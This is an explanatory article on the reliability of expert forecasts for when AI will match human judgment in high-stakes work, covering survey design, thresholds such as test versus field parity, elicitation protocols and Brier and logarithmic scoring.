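# How reliable expert forecasts are of when AI will match human judgment in high-stakes tasks

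## What an expert timeline says and what "human-level" can mean

An expert timeline is a date, or a spread of dates, that a specialist or a panel gives for when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level at a task. Researchers have collected such dates by survey since at least 2012, and they can inform decisions such as how many doctors to train or which systems to license. The research group AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

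Some of these dates concern high-stakes judgment, meaning decisions under uncertainty in which an error can injure or kill. A radiologist makes such decisions when looking for a tumour on a scan, as does an officer deciding whether a vehicle is a military target. Each can miss something that is there or see something that isn't, and the two errors rarely do equal harm. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers about 39 tasks and four occupations in the 2023 round of ESPAI, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Two of the occupations, surgeon and truck driver, involve high-stakes judgment, but much skilled work, such as writing a hit song, does not.

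### A forecast with a date and no fixed event

In January 2026 the podcast host Peter Diamandis asked Elon Musk when Optimus, the humanoid robot his company Tesla is developing, would be a better surgeon than the best surgeons. Musk answered "three years", then specified "three years at scale". According to The Independent, he expected there would probably be more Optimus robots that are great surgeons than surgeons on Earth. Fortune (2026) took this as a three-year deadline for the medical profession.

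Suppose that by January 2029 the robots have beaten a group of leading surgeons at cutting and stitching in a trial on artificial tissue, and that a few dozen hospitals use them for one common operation, with a surgeon standing by. Musk's supporters could point to the trial and call the forecast right. His critics could answer that no robot has decided whether a patient needs surgery, that none works unsupervised, and that human surgeons still vastly outnumber the robots. The two sides would agree on the facts but differ over what "better" measures (speed, complications or deaths), which parts of a surgeon's work count, and how much "at scale" adds.

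### Single dates, spreads of dates and calibration

A single year also leaves out how sure the forecaster is. Survey designers therefore often ask for the years by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The 50% year is the forecaster's median date. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked people working in AI for these three dates for machines able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from 170 respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

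The year 2040 is only part of the answer that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave. They put the chance of human-level machines by 2022 at one in ten, so the absence of such machines that year does not count against them. The word "predict" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person may predict the year when an event becomes more likely than not, while another predicts the year when it seems almost certain. Two such people who both agreed with Müller and Bostrom's figures would name 2040 and 2075.

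Some forecast ranges depend on a condition that readers easily overlook. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those years assume that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the year with even odds moves from 2050 to the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the two medians may come from different people.

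Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a surgeon tells each of a hundred patients that the risk of a complication is 30%, and about thirty of them have one, the surgeon is well calibrated. The same check works for dates. If a forecaster gives 10%, 50% and 90% years for twenty separate milestones, about two of the milestones should arrive by their 10% years, ten by their 50% years and eighteen by their 90% years. If sixteen arrive before their 50% years, the forecaster probably expects things too late.

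Checking whether forecasters are well calibrated requires many questions whose outcomes are now known. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will see half of all events arrive after the median date, so one late arrival proves very little. Scoring rules such as the Brier score give a number for how closely forecasts matched outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that nobody can score forecasts of human-level general AI in this way, because it is a single event that has not yet occurred. Narrower forecasts can be checked once their deadlines pass, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, but someone still has to decide what "outperform" meant.

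### Four thresholds

Most claims that AI will do a high-stakes job as well as a person refer to one of four events, and forecasters often don't say which.

| Threshold | The event | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Test parity | AI matches a stated group of people on a fixed set of cases under test conditions | Scores for both on the same cases |
| Field parity | AI matches people in ordinary practice, including rare cases and the cost of each kind of error | Outcomes for patients, road users or civilians over long use |
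| Independent operation | AI may act on its own judgment, with no human approving each decision | A licence, law or order, and a system working under it |
| Workforce replacement | Employers need far fewer people in the occupation because AI does the task | Staffing figures, with allowance for other causes |

A result from October 2026 shows the gap between the top two rows. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate before settling on an answer. Microsoft tested it on 304 very hard published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system scored 83%, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and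 internet searches. On emergency cases the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Against that comparison group, the system is far past test parity, but the result depends heavily on the choice of group. In a hospital, specialists or teams would take cases this hard, and Microsoft's comparison included neither. The system resembles a team, so the study compared a panel of AI agents with doctors working alone. When the doctors had their usual tools, their score rose from 22% to 36%, and the system's score fell from 3.7 times theirs to 2.3 times. These results don't establish field parity, because the study was a simulation and, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes, did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which is the kind of evidence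 needed to assess field parity.

The forecasts also set different bars for human-level performance. Müller and Bostrom set theirs at a typical human. The 2016 ESPAI, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), defined its milestones as matching or surpassing human experts or professionals. LEAP uses the 90th percentile, and Diamandis asked Musk about the best surgeons alive. A reader can infer little about when AI will meet one of these bars from a date given for another. Some definitions also include cost. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply" than workers, whereas LEAP allows a system to cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

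What "human-level" means also depends on which tasks are counted. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has spoken of human-level performance on "most, if not all professional tasks". A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objects that he seems to have in mind routine computer work such as writing documents, filling in spreadsheets and looking things up. If that is right, his forecast could come true with little high-stakes judgment involved.

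### Why the more accurate reader can be the worse judge

Field parity accounts for the harm done by each kind of error because accuracy, the share of cases a reader gets right, can rank the worse of two readers higher. In an invented example, a screening programme examines 10,000 patients, of whom 100 (1%) are ill, and two readers look at every scan. Reader A catches 60% of ill patients (sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of healthy ones (specificity). Reader B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The programme's doctors judge that missing one ill patient does as much harm as 20 false alarms.

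Reader A misses 40 of the 100 ill patients and raises false alarms for 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones (2%). Reader B misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms. Each reader's total harm, measured in false alarms, is the number of false alarms plus 20 for each missed case.

| | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 40 | 198 | 97.6% | 998 |
| Reader B | 10 | 495 | 95.0% | 695 |
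| A reader who clears everyone | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 2,000 |

Reader A is more accurate but does over 40% more harm. The most accurate reader in the table finds no ill people. Accuracy is misleading here because 99% of the patients are healthy, so small differences in how often readers clear healthy people affect it more than large differences in how often they catch ill ones.

The ranking depends on the figure of 20. Reader B catches 30 more ill patients than Reader A but raises 297 more false alarms, or about ten for each extra patient. Anyone who considers a missed case less harmful than ten false alarms should prefer Reader A. This is a judgment about harm, which knowledge about AI cannot settle. It is even more contentious in military targeting, because a false alarm may mean an attack on civilians.

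Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Test designers often include a far higher share of ill patients than a clinic would see, so that the test has enough of them to be informative. On a test with 100 ill and 100 healthy patients, Reader A gets 79% right and Reader B 92.5%, which reverses their order on accuracy although neither reader has changed. Suppose Reader B is an AI system whose sensitivity falls with older scanners and unusual patients. If it drops below about 75%, Reader A becomes the better choice, given the values the programme puts on each kind of error. A forecaster who had predicted a system "more accurate than Reader A" could then be right about the test and wrong about the clinic. With other numbers, the reverse could happen.

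### Why one expert can give dates decades apart

A breast-imaging specialist could, without contradiction, say that AI has already reached test parity and give median dates of 2031 for field parity, 2040 for independent operation and 2060 for workforce replacement. A newspaper could pick any of the four and report it as the expert's view of when AI matches radiologists. Field parity takes longer than test parity because rare cancers and poor images take years to accumulate. Independent operation needs regulators to approve it and someone to accept liability for missed cancers. Workforce replacement depends on what else radiologists do, and on whether cheaper reading leads hospitals to order more scans.

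To be consistent, a forecast only has to avoid giving an event a higher probability, and therefore an earlier median date, than another event it depends on. The four thresholds do not always depend on one another. A government might let AI read scans alone in a region with no radiologists well before the AI matches a good radiologist. Employers might also need far fewer people while a human still approves every decision, if each approval takes seconds.

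Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it affects society. On their account, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 may both be correct. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. But they warn against assuming the same lag for software, given that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

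Forecast dates shift even when only the share of tasks AI must be able to do changes. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that within 50 years it could automate 99%. By these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. This is worrying for high-stakes work, because the rare and difficult cases are often the ones in which people die.

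In the ESPAI survey, Grace and colleagues found a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. The two events ought to lie close together, and they suspect that the wording of the questions explains at least part of the gap. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption. For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build the system within a year if it chose to. The ESPAI dates are therefore not forecasts of when hospitals will use these systems.

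### Who makes the forecasts

Most survey dates come from AI researchers. They know the technology firsthand, but Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that affect the pace of progress. AI researchers' funding and standing also rise with confidence in the field, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join it.

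Practitioners such as radiologists, surgeons, professional drivers and military officers know what their work involves outside a test, including the cases that never reach a dataset. They also have livelihoods and professional standing to protect, which gives them a reason to see the remaining difficulties as large. Closeness to the work may have a similar effect even without self-interest. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which occupation would be among the last to become automatable, the most common category of answer was computer and mathematical work, ahead of healthcare.

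Company leaders know about unreleased systems and budgets that outsiders can't see, but they also sell the technology they are forecasting. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised "medical superintelligence in the next few years" and invited engineers to join his team. Musk gave a three-year timeline for robot surgeons as head of the company that would make them. Later that month, he warned that production would start slowly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. A bold date can attract investors and staff, while caution about production protects the company if deliveries are late. These incentives alone don't justify discarding the forecasts, but readers need to work out which audience the speaker had in mind.

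Professional forecasters have the clearest incentive to be accurate because their reputations depend on their scores. Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes how the company Good Judgment Inc. adds the most accurate performers from its open tournament to the superforecaster pool. Superforecasters usually lack specialist knowledge of tasks such as hospital care or driving. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether such knowledge or forecasting skill should count for more in forecasts of human-level AI.

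## How dates are collected from experts

Most published dates for human-level AI come from online surveys in which experts enter a few numbers. How a survey team chooses respondents, words the question and processes the answers can shift the date by decades, even if nobody's opinion changes. ESPAI is a good example to follow from start to finish because its researchers publish their questions, data and methods.

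### Who answers

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one leading journal. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). Earlier rounds drew on only two conferences. In 2016, 352 people responded (21%), and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses (17%) for the next round. Such rates are common in large surveys of specialists, but they leave room for participation bias, where people who respond hold different views from people who don't.

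The team tried to limit this bias in advance. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI's dangers, for instance, would have no special reason to respond. It also tested payment in a pilot that offered $50 to one group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered the reward to everyone.

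Afterwards the team compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Citation counts had no significant effect on the dates people gave, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably matters little. The shortage of industry researchers is more of a concern because company staff are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems. In the 2016 round, non-respondents had on average 65% more citations than respondents, a difference that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes as small.

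A comparison like this detects bias only if the bias correlates with something in a public profile. It cannot distinguish a researcher who deleted the invitation because she thinks such forecasts are worthless from a colleague who was on holiday. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but few of the people giving dates had studied the question in depth.

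### What they are asked

Each respondent sees a random selection of questions, including four of the 39 tasks, which gives around 250 answers per task. The tasks range from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. They do not include diagnosing patients, driving or identifying targets, so readers interested in high-stakes work have to rely on the questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

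Forecasts for tasks are hard to check because a task counts as feasible once a lab could build a system to do it within a year. If no lab builds one, someone has to judge whether a lab could have. Occupations have a separate standard, which requires machines to do the job unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

For each task or occupation, the respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents get the "fixed probabilities" form and estimate how many years it will take for the chance that AI can do the work to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the "fixed years" form and estimate the chance that AI can do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two forms are logically equivalent, because the answers to both are points on the same curve of probability over time.

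### From three numbers to a headline year

Three pairs leave the years in between blank, so the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers. The curve gives that person's probability that the event will have happened by any given year. Grace and colleagues use a gamma curve, a smooth shape that starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. They then average the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

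Here Fᵢ(t) is respondent i's probability that the event will have happened by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It may differ from every respondent's own 50% date and from the average of those dates.

Before this, the team cleans the data. It removes answers that give a lower probability for a later date, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by every later date. When a respondent types "never", the team enters 100 million years.

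Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis with different choices at each step. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match every answer exactly. The pooled result hardly changed, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable. Respondents never saw the curves, however, so they could not correct them.

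The choice between mean and median matters more, mainly for the early and late dates. Suppose five experts put the chance of an event by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The mean is about 28% and the median is 5%. For 2100 they give 10%, 80%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 77% and the median is 95%. Using the median therefore gives a later date for a small chance of the event and an earlier date for a large chance. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, though the year when the chance reaches 50% changed little.

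The published method takes the mean of respondents' probabilities, which does not reach an 80% chance that machines could do all occupations until 2843. Many respondents put the chance close to zero even for 2100, and the mean can't reach 80% until some of their probabilities rise. Adamczewski prefers the median but rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low".

His largest change to the headline date came from treating "all tasks" and "all occupations" as two versions of one question and giving them equal weight. This moved the year by which the forecast gives a 50% chance from the published 2047, for tasks alone, to 2073. He combined them because six of the seven articles he found citing either result gave only the earlier date, for tasks. But if respondents understood the two questions differently, the combined date doesn't answer either one.

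Adamczewski's advice on presentation is easier to accept. He recommends reporting two probabilities, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, along with the range of expert opinion. For 2048, the middle half of expert estimates ranged from 1% to 60%. A health ministry planning surgical training would learn more from that range than from any single year.

### How the wording changes the answer

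AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers to both forms of the question. In the table, the second column comes from people who named years, and the last two come from people who named probabilities.

| Milestone (2016 survey) | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% | 95% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% | 50% |
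| All tasks | 40 | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% | 3% |

Researchers asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a date 40 years away, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. For surgeons, the first question puts the 50% chance at about 2046 and the second at about 2066. For truck drivers, both questions put it at ten years, but one group gave a 90% chance within 20 years and the other gave 75%.

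The effect persisted in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that experts gave even odds of AI being able to do all tasks within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities form, and within 34 years in the fixed-years form. They don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but if one form is about right, averaging moves the result away from it.

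Asking about occupations instead of tasks makes a larger difference. The 2023 headline dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the gap also appears in the raw answers. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median respondent expected a 50% chance to be reached in 20 years for all tasks and in 70 years for all occupations. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

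Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for why experts gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made automating all occupations look harder. Some people may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", and some may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. Each explanation would call for a different correction, and the survey doesn't show which ones apply.

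Both effects complicate comparisons between surveys. A ten-year difference between a poll of doctors and a poll of AI researchers could come entirely from the form of the question. ESPAI assigned the question forms at random, which makes it possible to measure these effects, unlike in a survey with only one wording.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

Survey teams can also misdescribe their results. In 2025, LEAP gave its panelists three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. It had actually asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality.

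Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. A predicted share of votes is not a probability: a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher chance than 55% of winning the election. The detailed case came from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Take an expert who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid, and with 20% probability if it were not. Her chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

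0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

or 36%, well above her chance that progress is rapid. If the 90% and 20% are instead shares of the panel, the same sum gives the average share she should expect. Whether she should report it depends on the scoring rule. A rule that penalises squared errors rewards an answer of 36%, while one that penalises the plain size of the error rewards 20%, the share in the likelier of the two futures.

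Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a survey, especially when the scenarios fill more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel said he had answered the plain question by mistake. Nobody knows how many others made the same mistake, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that a count of votes will settle the question and let the institute score the forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. They also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that as a fair point.

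titotal proposed asking for the plain probability as well as the vote. That would suit high-stakes forecasts too, because the event that can be scored (a vote, a licence, a test result) often differs from the event that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute has since moved closer to asking the plain question. In April and May 2026, its staff asked panelists for their timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

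### Structured procedures

Long before these surveys, researchers had developed structured elicitation to get careful estimates from small groups of experts. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, each meant to reduce a known bias. Three widely used versions are Delphi, IDEA and SHELF.

**Delphi** began at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s. Its usual steps are:

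1. A facilitator sends the same questions to experts, who answer separately and anonymously.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of the answers, often with the reasons of those furthest from the middle.
3. The experts revise their answers in the light of the summary.
4. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the facilitator takes the median of the last round.

Anonymity is meant to reduce deference, since nobody knows which answer came from the most senior person. Experts may also learn from the summary about evidence they had missed. In a 1999 review of experiments, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary face-to-face groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties.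 Many of those experiments used students and questions with known answers, so they are weaker evidence about specialists forecasting decades ahead. Experts may also move towards the median only because it is the group's answer, and their agreement can then be mistaken for knowledge.

**IDEA** stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman and colleagues at the University of Melbourne developed it, partly through a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Its steps follow the name:

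1. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a private estimate. For a quantity, this means the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies in the range.
2. The group sees the anonymous answers and discusses the evidence and any differences in how members read the question.
3. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

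A four-part question asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, then their best guess, then their confidence level. Asking for the extremes first is meant to reduce anchoring, which is settling on one number and adjusting too little from it. Asking for a confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the question on health and ecology experts in 2010. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time contained it about 68% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than with a three-part version. The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to clear up misreadings and a private second estimate to limit group pressure. When Victoria Hemming and colleagues used it for questions about the Great Barrier Reef in 2018, accuracy generally improved after discussion. Those questions had answers within a short time,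 unlike most questions about human-level AI.

**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, comes from the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. It aims at a single agreed distribution:

1. The organisers write a summary of the evidence and train the experts on a practice question.
2. Each expert privately gives a plausible range, a median and the quartiles (the values with a 25% and a 75% chance of lying above the truth).
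3. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group.
4. After discussion, the group agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe having heard it all.
5. The facilitator points out what the agreed curve implies, such as a one-in-twenty chance before 2030, and adjusts it if the group objects.

The evidence summary counters the influence of recent or vivid events, and the last step catches curves that misstate what the experts think. There is less direct evidence that SHELF improves accuracy than there is for the other two methods. Most of its support comes from research on the separate steps, and few studies have compared the distributions its groups agree on with actual outcomes. Because the group must agree, the result also depends heavily on how well the facilitator restrains dominant members.

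Roger Cooke's method adds another element, weighting experts by their results on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know.

### What the AI surveys leave out

ESPAI keeps the first private estimate and drops nearly everything that follows it.

| Step | Problem it targets | In ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared summary of evidence | Reliance on recent or vivid events | No, apart from short notes on some tasks |
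| Training and practice | Overconfidence | No |
| Extremes before the best guess | Anchoring | No; people name the 10%, 50% and 90% years in that order, or give chances for set years |
| Private first answer | Deference | Yes |
| Feedback, discussion and a second answer | Missed evidence, misread questions | No |
| Showing people their fitted curve | Distortion by the analysts | No |

The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire included optional boxes where respondents could comment on how they had interpreted a question and which considerations had mattered. AI Impacts did not share these comments with other respondents for a second round. LEAP goes further by having its panelists explain their forecasts in writing and answer new questions each month, many of which the institute can later score. But it is still a survey, with no facilitated discussion before the final answer.

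Large surveys collect answers separately mainly because of their size. A facilitator can guide ten surgeons through a day of discussion, but not 2,778 researchers who have each agreed to about 16 minutes. Separate answers also have the advantage that individual mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. Mistakes caused by a question's wording don't cancel in the same way, because everyone who gets the question reads the same wording. A larger sample makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

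A feedback round showing the group's forecasts would probably have surprised many of ESPAI's respondents. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task. 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much".

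## How dated forecasts are scored

To score a forecast, an analyst compares the stated probability with what happened. The most common measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for that question is

(p − y)²

The overall score is the average over all questions. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

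The logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the penalty is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
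| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0% | 1.00 | Infinite |

The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. Lowering a forecast from 10% to 1% for an event that then happens adds 0.17 to the Brier score but doubles the logarithmic score. An expert who gives an event a 0% probability and sees it happen gets an infinite logarithmic score, so their average can never be finite again. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

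### Why honest probabilities score best

Both scores are strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, this means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a surgeon believes there is a 30% chance that a robot will pass a certain trial by 2030, and she states the probability q. By her own beliefs, her expected Brier score is

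0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening by a given date. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 plus the square of the difference between 30% and the probability she states. She can't change the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the event, but she can make the second term zero by stating 30%. If she says 10% to sound hard-headed, her expected score rises to 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, the same understatement raises her expected penalty from 0.61 to 0.76.

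Other plausible measures lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and her best answer would be 0%. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% also lacks it, because 51% scores the same as 99%.

### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

An analyst can split an average Brier score into three parts by grouping the questions according to the probability the forecaster gave:

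Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave a group of events and the share of those events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, so it is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself, so it depends only on the events.

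Suppose an expert gives ten milestones a 20% chance each, and three happen, and gives ten others an 80% chance each, and seven happen. The calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01, because the share that happened in each group is ten percentage points from the forecast. Discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04, because each share is 20 points from the overall 50%. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

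Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify who is more likely to win. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, but her Brier score is better (0.0085 against 0.0099) because she separates likely winners from unlikely ones.

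### From three dates to one score

To score a forecast that gives a range of dates, the analyst picks a checkpoint and reads off the probability that the event would have happened by then. The 2016 ESPAI asked when AI would be able to transcribe speech as accurately as an ordinary person, despite background noise and varied accents. Among respondents asked to give a number of years, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%.

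Levermore (2023) checked the survey's tasks in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. The survey counted a task as feasible if a lab could build the system within a year, so he subtracted a year and scored the forecasts at 5.5 years. He judged that AI had achieved the transcription task.

No respondent gave a probability for 5.5 years, so Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated point, 10% at 5 years. The squared error is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Linear interpolation between that point and 50% at 10 years would give 14% and a squared error of 0.74. Levermore acknowledged that rounding down makes the experts look more conservative than they were.

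The wording of the question affects the score more than rounding does here. AI Impacts reports that respondents asked for probabilities gave a median of 65% within 10 years. A straight line from zero at the time of the survey gives 36% after 5.5 years, for an error of 0.41. None of these scores proves that the forecast was poor, because each is based on a single event.

### When judges disagree

If Levermore had judged the task unachieved, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.01 instead of 0.81. A commenter on his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, was scoring the same survey and planned to count the task as unachieved, citing Beaver's *Is AI at human parity yet?* (2022). In 2016, Microsoft had reported human-level error rates on a standard set of telephone calls. But Beaver cited later tests in which commercial services had word error rates of 10–14%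 on YouTube clips and 32–59% on average for non-native speakers.

Levermore replied that the task specified a typical human, and that OpenAI's Whisper system came close to professional transcribers. The Microsoft result was test parity, whereas the survey's wording, which mentioned accents and noise, was closer to field parity. The two judges had the same evidence but disagreed about how much of everyday speech the system had to handle.

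A few such disputes over whether AI has achieved a task can change the verdict on a whole survey. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15 out of 32. He changed two judgments after reading the comments, and calculated that changing his judgment on writing a high-school essay as well would worsen the experts' average score from 0.21 to 0.24. He also counted the video game Angry Birds as unbeaten, mostly because no lab had seriously tried to beat it.

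Careful drafting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus has had to annul about 8% of its questions. Wrong judgments also weaken forecasters' incentive to report their true beliefs. Paleka and colleagues show that if judges make errors at a steady rate, a forecaster can improve her logarithmic score by keeping her probabilities away from 0% and 100%.

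### Questions that have not settled yet

A question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can be settled as soon as the event happens, but otherwise it stays open until the deadline. All questions settled before their deadlines are therefore ones where the event happened.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of achieving each of 100 tasks within five years and a 50% chance within ten. One forecaster correctly gives every task a 50% chance within ten years, and another gives 95%. After five years, AI has achieved about ten tasks, and only the forecasts for those ten can be scored. On these, the first forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25, and the second's is 0.0025. After ten years, all 100 can be scored, and the second forecaster's average is about 0.45, against 0.25 for the first.

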